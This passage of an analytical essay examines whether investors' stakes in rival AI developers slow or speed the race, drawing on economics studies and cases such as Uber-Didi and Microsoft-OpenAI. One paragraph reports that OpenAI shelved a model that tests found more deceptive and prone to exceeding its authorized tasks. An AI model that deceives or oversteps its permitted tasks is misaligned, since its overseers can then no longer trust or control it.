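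Azar and colleagues' measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's market share on each route. If one airline leaves a route, the others' market shares and fares can both rise, even though nobody has traded any airline stock. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) argued in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that the measure's link with fares came from market shares, not ownership. Azar and colleagues replied that gaps in the data kept the critics' main check from holding market shares fixed as intended. Dennis and colleagues then published their own reply.

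This dispute is too unsettled to support any estimate for AI. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices fit better with companies that ignore their shareholders' other holdings. An index fund's interests are also less clear than an airline study might suggest. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy may want AI to be cheap, because most of the companies it owns will buy it.

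Stakes may have more effect when rivals are already trying to cooperate. Many countries have introduced leniency programs, which make illegal cartels harder to sustain by letting a member escape punishment if it confesses. *Minority Share Acquisitions and Collusion*, by Heim, Hueschelrath and colleagues, uses data from 63 countries between 1990 and 2013. In some countries but not others, companies bought many more stakes in their rivals, especially large rivals, in the year a program began. A plausible explanation is that cartel members bought shares in each other to make cheating less attractive.

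Stakes could support an agreement between AI developers to slow down in the same way, apart from the legal risk. But a one-way stake reduces only the investor's temptation to cheat, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic would not discourage Anthropic from breaking the agreement.

### Research after a company buys into a rival

*Horizontal Minority Stake Acquisitions and Patent Activity* (Feyler, Heim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a stake slows research. It uses patents from 34 countries between 2001 and 2019 to compare companies involved in minority purchases between rivals with similar companies that were not. The companies involved later received fewer patents, and other inventors cited their patents less often.

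*Horizontal Minority Shareholdings and Innovation Incentives* (Feyler, 2023) suggests that the investee cuts back on research, rather than the investor. The investee's research spending fell by about a fifth in the three years after the investment, relative to similar companies. This preliminary estimate is weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. The investor's spending fell by much less, and the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

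This is the opposite of what Shelegia and Spiegel's model predicts for most innovations. Spiegel also co-wrote the patent study. The investor might have used its influence to hold the investee back, or the companies might have shared research that they used to do separately. Some investees may also have sold a stake because they were already in trouble.

None of these explanations fits Anthropic well. Its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the board, and most of Amazon's and Google's money went into the company rather than to earlier shareholders. Feyler's result is more relevant to a developer whose investor can veto its budgets or bought shares from earlier shareholders.

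Common ownership has a more mixed effect on research. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, measured how similar pairs of US companies were in the technology they patented and the products they sold. Shared owners should want more research when the companies' technology is similar, because spillovers are more likely, and less when their products are similar.

IBM and Intel, for example, scored 0.76 for technology but only 0.01 for products. On the technology scale, 1 means identical and the average pair scores 0.038. Shared owners should encourage research at such a pair. IBM and Apple scored about 0.65 on both measures, so the two effects oppose each other. Overall, more common ownership was associated with more innovation at about half of the companies and less at the other half. In an earlier version of *Innovation*, companies whose products overlapped most had 8.4% fewer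 citation-weighted patents when common ownership was high than when it was low.

Google and Anthropic resemble IBM and Apple because they use similar methods and sell to the same customers. The study therefore gives little reason to expect common owners to strongly increase or reduce their research. Antón and colleagues also used the BlackRock purchase from the airline study to test whether ownership was the cause. They found limited evidence that common ownership increased patenting where technology was similar and no robust evidence that it reduced innovation between competitors.

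Kini, Lee and Shen found in *Common Institutional Ownership and Product Market Threats* that common ownership generally led companies to invest more and develop more products. They studied mergers between financial institutions, which suddenly gave many competing companies the same large shareholder. Anyone who argues that common ownership would slow the AI race has to explain why its effect would be different in AI.

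### Products that arrive late or never

One of the few studies to measure speed is about generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies can sell once a drug's patents expire. In *Common Ownership and Market Entry*, Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) examined 395 US drug markets that opened to generics between 2004 and 2014. They paired each original drug with every company that could plausibly copy it, giving 34,144 pairs. The company entered the market within 18 months in only 2.8% of these pairs.

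They measured how far the same investors owned both companies in each pair. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap, a typical difference between pairs, reduced the chance of entry by 13% to 16%. If shared investors held more than half of the two companies' combined shareholdings, the chance fell by more than half. The first generic also arrived later in markets with more of these strong links. An increase of one standard deviation in such links added about three months to an average wait of 18 months.

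Investors might have chosen their holdings because they already knew which drugs would face competition. To check this, Newham and colleagues used membership of a pharmaceutical stock index, since index funds buy every company in it regardless of the prospects of any one drug. The estimates were similar, though less precise.

The size of the effect makes sense given what the shareholders stood to lose. The paper cites an estimate that keeping generics out is worth about $4.3 billion to the original maker, while entering is worth about $204 million to the copier. The ten largest shareholders of a typical copier owned 51% of it and 6.5% of the original maker. With those average stakes, they would gain about $104 million from the copier's entry and lose about $280 million through their shares in the original maker.

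It therefore mattered that entry destroyed far more profit than it created, and that the copier's managers had reason to listen to its shareholders. The condition about profit is doubtful in AI, where a new model often attracts new customers as well as taking them from rivals. The condition about shareholders fails at Anthropic and Alphabet, where the founders hold most of the votes. Index funds have more influence at Amazon and Microsoft.

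Newham and colleagues' main data contained no case in which one drug company owned a minority stake in a rival, so the study provides no direct evidence on cross-investment. A generic drug maker was 5.5 percentage points less likely to enter the market if the original maker owned it, and 2.5 points less likely if the two had exactly the same shareholders, so full ownership had about twice the effect.

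Venture capital investors can slow a company more directly, by refusing to fund it. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2019) examines what happens to a drug start-up when a competitor's similar project moves ahead. If the two companies shared an investor, the one that had fallen behind was less likely to continue its project or raise more venture money.

The study covered 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 start-ups, 39% of which shared an investor with a close competitor, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. In one example, NEA had invested in both Intarcia and Rhythm, which each had an obesity drug. When Rhythm's drug reached the second stage of clinical trials in 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia. Intarcia gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

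The effect was strongest for investors with large stakes. In an earlier summary, Li and colleagues found it only in markets with few competitors. Other investors often did not replace the missing money, so a single investor could end a project. Anthropic and OpenAI have too many sources of money for one investor to do that, but a smaller developer may not. In China, Alibaba and Tencent have each funded several start-ups that compete with one another. If one of these start-ups fell behind, its investors might prefer it to work on something else.

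The investor's own model team is in a similar position to Intarcia. Amazon can't stop Anthropic's research, but it can cut Nova's budget at any time, and it owns enough of Anthropic to benefit if Anthropic gains Nova's customers. Fewer serious competitors would lower the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

But a shared investor usually helps a start-up survive. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) examines legal changes that protected investors from lawsuits when they held stakes in conflicting businesses. After the changes, more investors backed several companies in one industry, and more directors sat on several start-ups' boards. Start-ups with a shared investor raised more money, failed less often and were sold or listed more successfully. The two studies are compatible, because a shared investor could help most of its companies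 while dropping the few that fall behind. In a race, shared investors would therefore mean more competitors at the start and perhaps fewer near the end.

### Five rivalries linked by shares

Individual cases show how a stake worked alongside board seats, contracts and supply arrangements, details that the statistical studies mostly lose by averaging. The ownership figures in the table are approximate.

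| Case | Ownership link | Who set strategy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Didi, 2016 | Uber took 18% of Didi; Didi took 1.5% of Uber | Didi, within China | Uber left China |
| Uber and Grab, 2018 | Uber took 27.5% of Grab; SoftBank owned part of both | Grab, within Southeast Asia | Uber left the region |
| Alphabet and Uber, from 2013 | Alphabet bought 7% of Uber | Each company for itself | Both developed driverless cars |
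| ASML and its customers, 2012 | Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of ASML | ASML | Customers paid for faster research |
| Renault and Nissan, from 1999 | Renault owned up to 44% of Nissan; Nissan owned 15% of Renault | A shared chief executive from 2005 to 2017 | Cooperation, then a fight over control |

### Ride-hailing races that ended in a share swap

In 2016 Uber and its Chinese competitor Didi were paying drivers and passengers to use their apps. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber was losing $1 billion a year in China and that Didi's subsidies and losses were at least as large. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote in *Uber China Merges with Didi Chuxing* (2016) that neither company had yet made a profit there.

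On 1 August 2016, Uber agreed to hand its Chinese business to Didi. Uber China's owners received 20% of the combined company, and Didi invested $1 billion in Uber at a valuation of $68 billion (Kokalitcheva, 2016). Uber's own stake carried about 17.7% of the economic value but only 5.9% of the votes. Apple had invested $1 billion in Didi that May, so Uber could no longer expect its rival to run out of cash first. *How Apple Helped Didi Chuxing Outrun Uber in China* (Toh, 2016) reports that people close to the companies told Reuters that Apple's investment hastened Uber's decision.

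Prices then rose. The minimum fare for Didi's carpooling service in Beijing went from 10 to 12 yuan, the South China Morning Post reported. A year later, 86.6% of respondents to an online survey said rides cost more than before, according to Quartz. These figures overstate the deal's effect, because China had banned ride-hailing companies from charging less than their costs a few days before it, Quartz also reported. ChinaTravelNews reported that fares rose 20% to 30% in several cities while Didi and Uber were still separate companies.

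The race in China ended because Uber closed its business there, and Didi gave Uber shares in exchange. The companies' competition elsewhere supports this reading, because the shareholdings did not prevent it. In 2018, while each company still owned part of the other, Didi bought Uber's Brazilian competitor 99 and launched its own service in Mexico and Australia.

In an equivalent AI deal, Amazon would stop developing Nova and give its researchers and chips to Anthropic in return for more shares. That would remove a competitor, but Amazon might spend the savings on another race. Kalanick said leaving China freed "substantial resources" for other projects, including self-driving cars.

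Uber made a similar deal in March 2018, selling its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. This time the two companies had a powerful shareholder in common, SoftBank, which owned a large part of Grab and had just bought about 15% of Uber, with two seats on Uber's board. A SoftBank executive had said publicly that Uber should concentrate on markets outside Asia. Antón and colleagues cite SoftBank's ride-hailing stakes as an example of a common owner using its influence to reduce competition.

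SoftBank probably made the deal easier to reach, but Uber might well have made it anyway. Uber had left China in 2016 and merged its Russian business with a competitor's in 2017, before SoftBank owned any Uber shares. Uber was also losing money in Southeast Asia, and its new chief executive was preparing to list the company.

Singapore's competition authority concluded in September 2018 that Uber would not have left the country soon without its deal with Grab. It found that fares, after discounts, had risen by 10% to 15%, and fined the two companies a total of S$13 million (about US$9.5 million). It also ordered Grab to stop requiring drivers to use only its app. Gojek, another competitor, entered Singapore two months later. In the contest models, too, when two companies stop competing with each other, a third increases its effort and partly offsets the drop in theirs.

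No investor in AI has SoftBank's position at both Anthropic and OpenAI. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI but did not take part in Anthropic's placement, and common owners such as Sequoia and MGX are not known to control the developers' strategies. The condition to watch for is a shareholder with board seats at two developers and a large enough share of each to profit from a merger.

### A stake that did not stop a race

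Google's venture capital arm invested $258 million in Uber in August 2013, and David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, joined Uber's board. Google had been developing driverless cars since 2009. If Google succeeded, a driverless taxi service could undercut Uber, which paid human drivers. In early 2015 Uber hired dozens of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and began developing its own driverless cars.

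Drummond left Uber's board in August 2016 because Alphabet's and Uber's businesses increasingly overlapped. That month Uber agreed to buy Otto, a driverless truck company founded by Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving car project. The project, by then renamed Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files. The companies settled a year later, and Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, which added to the stake Alphabet already held in Uber.

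Alphabet had little reason to hold back Waymo, its driverless-car company, to protect its stake in Uber. When Uber listed its shares in 2019, Alphabet's 5% was worth about $4 billion. Morgan Stanley had estimated in 2018 that Waymo could be worth $175 billion, and even if that estimate was several times too high, Waymo's potential value far exceeded that of the stake. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth $147 billion when Anthropic listed its shares, which is large enough that it could plausibly influence Google's decisions.

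Uber, the investee, had no financial reason to hold back. Before Uber bought Otto, Levandowski texted Kalanick that he saw driverless cars as a race they had to win. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the car's operator, who was not watching the road, but found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

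The investigators did not blame competition with Waymo, so the crash doesn't prove that the race made Uber careless. However, Alphabet's stake evidently didn't make Uber careful, since it gave the company no reason to test its cars more slowly, and Drummond's board seat had no lasting effect on Uber's plans. Investors' shares in Anthropic and OpenAI today likewise give those companies no reason to do more safety work, so investors who want it need to ask for it in a contract.

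### Customers who paid for faster technology

In 2012 ASML was struggling to finish a new kind of machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print smaller circuits on chips. Its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, were rival chipmakers that all needed the machine. They agreed to pay about €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML and another €1.38 billion towards its research over five years. Their shares had no votes except in unusual circumstances, and ASML could sell the resulting machines to any chipmaker.

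Only the research money added to ASML's funds, because ASML returned the €3.85 billion from the share purchase to its other shareholders. The shares gave the three customers part of the profit they were helping ASML make, which made it easier to justify paying for research that their competitors would also use.

How much time they gained is uncertain, because nobody knows how long the new machines would have taken without the money. Samsung began mass production with them in 2018 and TSMC in 2019, later than ASML had once hoped. The money was also meant to speed up machines for larger silicon wafers, but ASML put that work on hold in 2013. Intel paid the most of the three but benefited last, and did not use extreme ultraviolet light in mass production until 2023.

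This stake sped up a technology because the investors were ASML's customers and lost nothing from its faster progress. Amazon and Google, by contrast, supply the company they invested in and also compete with it. OpenAI's warrants in AMD are closer to the ASML case, since OpenAI buys AMD's chips and does not make competing ones for sale. Amazon's joint work with Anthropic on Trainium has a similar effect, because better chips help both companies' models. In all these arrangements, the shared supplier's progress speeds up the race, and it also reaches developers that invested nothing if the supplier sells to everyone.

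### Renault and Nissan

Renault rescued Nissan in 1999 by buying 36.8% of it for about $5 billion, and later increased its stake to more than 43%. Nissan bought 15% of Renault, but could not vote those shares under French law because Renault effectively controlled Nissan. The two companies bought parts together and shared designs, and from 2005 Carlos Ghosn ran both.

If Renault completely controlled Nissan while owning 43% of it, Renault would want Nissan's managers to value one euro of Renault's profit as much as about €2.30 of Nissan's. This follows from the weighting that Vives restates. Nissan's managers worried about similar favoritism toward Renault. In 2013, for example, the alliance decided to build a small Nissan car at a Renault factory near Paris that was short of work. The French government, a large shareholder in Renault, had long pressed for more production in France.

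In 2015 the French government bought more Renault shares to secure double voting rights. Nissan feared that the government would soon influence its decisions too, and Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's management. After Japanese prosecutors arrested Ghosn in 2018 over his pay, relations broke down. Ghosn has said that Nissan executives plotted against him to prevent a full merger. In 2023 the companies agreed to limit each other to 15% of the votes, and Renault put most of its remaining Nissan shares into a trust.

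Nissan and Renault duplicated research despite their close ties. Each developed its own electric car, the Leaf and the Zoe, on different platforms and with batteries from different suppliers. The companies shared a chief executive and had a reason to save money, but their separate engineering teams each wanted to build their own car. A stake in Anthropic would be even less likely to lead Google's engineers to give up work on Gemini.

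The dispute between Renault and Nissan was about voting rights, which Amazon and Google don't have at Anthropic. But Nissan had to accept Renault's terms in 1999 because it was close to bankruptcy, and an AI developer that ran short of money while owing billions for compute could be in the same position. Its cloud supplier would be the obvious rescuer, and could turn a non-voting stake into a controlling one in a single funding round unless the developer's charter or a regulator prevented it.

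## Compare the prediction with what AI companies have done

Owning part of a rival has not stopped Microsoft, Amazon or Google from building their own AI models. Microsoft's efforts became much more ambitious after it renegotiated its rights at OpenAI in October 2025. Before that, however, it gave OpenAI computing power that Microsoft's own researchers could have used.

The table sets out what each expectation predicts. Both can be right about the same company at different times.

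| | If the stake slows the race | If the partnership speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's own models | Smaller budget, later releases, no undercutting of the investee | Better models sooner than the investor could have built alone |
| Investee's models | Little change | Larger models sooner |
| Investor's reasons | Protect the value of its shares | Catch up with other rivals |

### Signs that investors held back

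According to the FTC staff's study, executives at one investor agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI. This is still the clearest evidence that a stake can replace an investor's own research, but the published version of the study leaves out the company's name, the date and any effect on the company's budget.

The executives may have wanted to protect their shares, as the contest models assume, or to avoid paying for the same research twice. Either motive would lead the investor to shrink its own program. But a company that only wants to avoid duplication may give its partner the money it saves, in which case total spending on the race doesn't fall.

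Investors have also built products on a partner's models when they might have waited for their own. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. FTC staff cite a Reuters report from August 2024 that Amazon had turned to Claude for the new version of its Alexa voice assistant. A company that can sell a good product using its partner's model has less reason to rush to develop its own.

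The best evidence of an investor holding back comes from Nadella's testimony in May 2026, which GeekWire covered. Nadella called the decision to invest in OpenAI a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert computing power from its own AI teams. It did so because computing power was scarce, not to protect the value of its shares in OpenAI. This probably didn't slow the race as a whole, because the computing power went to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT.

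The stake alone seems to have had little effect on Microsoft's development of its own large models. In February 2020, seven months after first investing in OpenAI, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, then the largest published language model. In October 2021, it and Nvidia announced one about 30 times larger. From 2023, Microsoft was better known for its small Phi models, and it did not release a large general-purpose model of its own until MAI-1-preview in August 2025. The contract that restricted its AGI work may explain the gap, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the restriction's start date.

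### Signs that investors used the partnership to catch up

The FTC staff's study also quotes the document that called a partnership a "bridge" until the investor's own model was competitive. That investor wanted to become a significant supplier of advanced models itself. The staff did not name the companies, so this document and the "double-spend" remark could come from the same investor at different times.

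Microsoft has acted in line with the bridge plan since late 2025, whether or not it wrote the document. In November 2025, Suleyman said that Microsoft "needs to be self-sufficient in AI" and must train frontier models of all sizes with its own data and compute (Dataconomy, 2025). According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), the new superintelligence team was a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race for AGI.

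In June 2026 Microsoft launched seven models. According to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, the company trains its models from scratch, without distilling other developers' models. The launch keynote, reproduced in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), included a forecast that frontier models would use a thousand times more compute within a few years. Ali Farhadi, who was leading the superintelligence team by August, described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency in an interview with Foley (2026) for *Microsoft 2.5*.

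On 15 October 2026, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's new MAI-Base-2 outperformed the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used a quarter of the training compute. The comparison covered base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn a model into a product. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that relays a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, so Microsoft was still catching up. But its partnership with OpenAI had apparently given it a precise target that most of OpenAI's competitors lacked.

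Microsoft has also undercut its partners on price. On 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, it released seven more models. According to Microsoft's own figures in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.

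In the pricing version of De Haas and Paha's model, an investor raises its prices to protect its stake in a rival. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is probably too small to affect its pricing, but Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, and that stake loses some value whenever a customer leaves OpenAI for a cheaper Microsoft model. Microsoft's managers evidently thought the new customers were worth more than this loss, or expected them to leave OpenAI anyway.

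Amazon and Google show no such turning point. Amazon announced on 22 November 2024 that it was doubling its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion, then launched its Nova models 11 days later and Nova 2 in December 2025. Google was a leader in language models long before it invested in Anthropic. In April 2023, within months of its first investment, it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and that December it launched Gemini, which is now one of the strongest families of models available.

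Neither company publishes what it spends on its own models, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon would have spent more on Nova without its stake. Both publish their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. The table compares this spending with that of Meta, which builds its own models but has no known stake in a competing frontier developer. The figures come from the companies' annual results, and the companies gave the forecasts in early 2026.

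| Company | Stake in a rival | 2024 | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Anthropic | $52.5bn | $91.4bn | $175bn–$185bn |
| Amazon | Anthropic, later also OpenAI | About $83bn | About $131bn | About $200bn |
| Meta | None known | About $39bn | About $72bn | $115bn–$135bn |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figures don't fit the table. Its capital spending was $19 billion in the quarter to June 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and $37.5 billion in the quarter to December 2025.

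In 2025 capital spending grew by about 84% at Meta, 74% at Alphabet and 58% at Amazon. This order fits the prediction that a stake in a rival slows the investor, but Alphabet's forecast for 2026 implied faster growth than Meta's. Capital spending is also a poor measure of how hard a company races. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and both Amazon and Alphabet count data centers they build for customers such as Anthropic. If Amazon cut the budget for its own Nova models and built more capacity for Claude, its total might not change.

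### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

Emails disclosed in lawsuits show that Microsoft's leaders wanted to catch up with Google. Kevin Scott wrote to Nadella and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in June 2019, a month before the first investment. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is available as a court exhibit.

Scott had been dismissive of the leading AI groups while they were competing to build systems that played games. Then Microsoft tried to copy BERT-large, a Google language model, and took about six months to train it because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months and was using similar ones to improve its search engine. Scott wrote in an email to Nadella that he was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella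 copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

Confino (2024) credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Much of Scott's email is still blacked out, so it may contain other reasons.

Microsoft also feared losing out to Amazon's cloud business, according to trial emails described in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. By April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, it had begun to worry about OpenAI itself. Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with much of the profit.

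Microsoft also cared about financial return. In January 2023, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A return of that size would give Microsoft a reason to protect OpenAI's profits, but no one proposes in the emails quoted here that Microsoft compete less hard to protect them.

According to the FTC staff's study, at least one investor had a related motive. It saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer didn't train its models only on a competitor's chips. Cloud companies can therefore use stakes in AI developers as part of their separate rivalry with each other.

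Lawyers picked most of these documents to win a case, so they may not be typical of what Microsoft's leaders wrote. The 2019 email became public during the US government's search case against Google, where Microsoft's weakness probably helped Google's defense. The later ones come from Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Still, Scott and Nadella wrote their 2019 emails before they had any reason to defend the investment in court, so the emails are better evidence than later testimony.

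### OpenAI's request to its investors

In October 2024, OpenAI asked the investors in a $6.6 billion funding round not to back five companies it saw as close competitors. Tong, Cai and Hu reported the request in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, citing unnamed sources. The list included Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. The other two were Perplexity and Glean, according to S&P Global (2024).

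Altman also discussed the idea in a private message, quoted in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, writing that OpenAI now had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) notes that the request was not legally binding. Microsoft, Nvidia and Altimeter all took part in the round but did not follow the request for long, and have since invested in Anthropic. Clark explains in *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that investors increasingly fund rival AI companies to hedge their bets.

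The request suggests that OpenAI cared more about keeping money from its rivals than about any moderating effect of shared ownership. If it had expected investors who also held shares in Anthropic to make the race less intense, it might have welcomed them. The request is only weak evidence about whether shared ownership has that effect, because a company can want its rivals to run short of money either way. Investors who complied would have reduced both common ownership and the number of well-funded developers, and these changes could have opposite effects on the risk of an unsafe race.

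### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both showed or promised some restraint in 2026. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

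A few weeks before Anthropic made its stock market filing public, Dario Amodei argued in an essay for slower development of the most advanced models (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By mid-September Anthropic had also promised outside evaluation of its models and suggested pacing that might delay new ones. *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported that Anthropic's "top rival", presumably OpenAI, had done the same. In November Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, in response to reports that many employees of both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Of these episodes, only OpenAI's is known to have changed a release date.

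There is no public evidence that Microsoft, Amazon or Google asked for any of this restraint or tried to stop it. The contest models would not predict the restraint, because a one-way stake gives the investee no reason of its own to slow down. The investor would have to use its influence to slow the investee, and such discussions may never become public.

There is more evidence about shareholders in general. Primack found that investors were as eager for Anthropic's shares after the promises as before. Anthropic could still earn much more from the models it already sold, and one "cynical argument" was that pacing would improve its finances by reducing spending on compute. But Anthropic's minimum payments to its suppliers would keep that saving small in the short run. Primack also noted that Anthropic still needed money and that no frontier developer could go long without raising money from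 investors.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, but it did not promise to change course (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $74 midpoint of the range the company had expected in mid-November. Anthropic's views on safety evidently didn't deter them, though they may simply have doubted that the company would slow down much.

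Shareholders have pushed Microsoft in the other direction. A lawsuit filed in August 2026 accuses its leaders of praising the OpenAI partnership while the company fell behind other AI developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. These are only allegations, but managers who might be sued for falling behind have a reason to race even if their company owns a stake in a rival.

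### Why this record does not settle the cause

Companies tend to invest where they already expect a race. Scott's email shows that Microsoft invested in OpenAI because it was behind and wanted to catch up. Microsoft would probably have tried to catch up another way if OpenAI had refused its money. The worry about being behind, rather than the investment itself, may therefore explain Microsoft's later rush to build models.

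AI revenue, compute and the supply of skilled researchers also grew throughout this period. That growth would make an effect of the size the models predict almost impossible to see. For example, Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025. If its stake in Anthropic had made that spending 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, spending would have risen 102% without the stake, but nobody could identify that effect from the 74% alone.

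The investors are also too few and too similar to separate the effects of ownership from those of selling compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each bought shares in a developer and rented it computing power as part of the same partnership. Meta has no such stake, but it also has no large cloud business, so a difference between Meta and Amazon could come from either the stake or the cloud business.

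### The comparison that would help most

Following one investor before and after a change in its rights would be more informative, because its size, managers and main business stay roughly the same. Microsoft's agreement of October 2025 is the best example so far. It ended the general restriction on Microsoft's own AGI work, while Microsoft remained a large owner of OpenAI, with a stake of about 27%, down from 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

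In the proportional contest, that fall in the stake would raise Microsoft's effort by only about 10%. GeekWire reported that the agreement also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns from OpenAI. This gave Microsoft more to gain from OpenAI's success, and so a reason to compete less hard. But Microsoft set up a superintelligence team within days, and within a year it had trained a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). This suggests that the contract had held Microsoft back more than its shares in OpenAI did.

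However, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview two months before the agreement, so its return to large models began before the restriction ended. Some of the later models might have appeared even under the old contract, or Microsoft might have started early because it expected a new one. Since April 2026 it has also had a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, which gives it another reason to develop its own.

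A reviewer could account for industry-wide growth by comparing Microsoft with Amazon and Google over the same months, provided Amazon's and Google's rights at Anthropic did not change much. If the compute Microsoft used to train its own models rose fivefold while Amazon's and Google's rose threefold, the extra growth at Microsoft would be a rough estimate of the new rights' effect. The comparison should start no later than early 2024, well before MAI-1-preview, and would need monthly figures for training compute, research staff and the share of chips each company kept for its own models. The companies don't publish these figures, but the FTC could demand them with the power it used for its 2024 study.

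If Amazon sold a large part of its Anthropic shares but kept its supply contract and its access to information, the same method would test the effect of ownership. The contest models predict that Amazon would then spend more on its own models. A regulator would need to start collecting the figures before the sale, since Amazon might change its plans as soon as it decided to sell.

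## Choose terms that would slow a race

Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up with rivals, win cloud customers and make money. A stake meant to slow a race would need different terms. Since 2018, people inside and outside the AI companies have proposed several ways to make a developer lose less when a rival wins, some of which would also reduce the number of rivals.

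### Shares in the leader

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that expected to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could reshape the whole economy, within a year, and that had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to do the same. He suggested that the company make deals with other developers, such as letting them hold shares in it. Those developers would then profit from its success and have less reason to rush, which would give the company more time for safety work.

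The contest models support giving the shares to followers. In the earlier all-pay auction, where the highest spender always wins, a follower's 14% stake in the leader cut total effort by 22%, while a 14% stake held by the leader in the follower had almost no effect.

The main objection is that the companies have to agree on who is ahead. Karnofsky's impression was that developers had very different views on this, and he expected deals to become easier once one had a clear lead. But by then the leader would be giving away part of a prize it expected to win. Two companies that each think they have an even chance can swap shares without either giving up much, so it may be better to sign early.

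Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic already resemble Karnofsky's idea. Karpf (2026) judged in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic and now together own 28% of it. Both still train their own models, and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has no stake in it.

### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor and the leading project would gain OpenAI's staff and chips.

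Under its Charter, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI to justify stepping aside, and it has since become less keen on doing so. Its new statement of principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), doesn't mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026). The Charter also offers OpenAI's shareholders nothing in return for giving up the race. Shares in the rival could compensate them, much as Didi's shares compensated Uber for leaving China.

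### A share of very large profits

Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. They suggested a threshold such as annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion.

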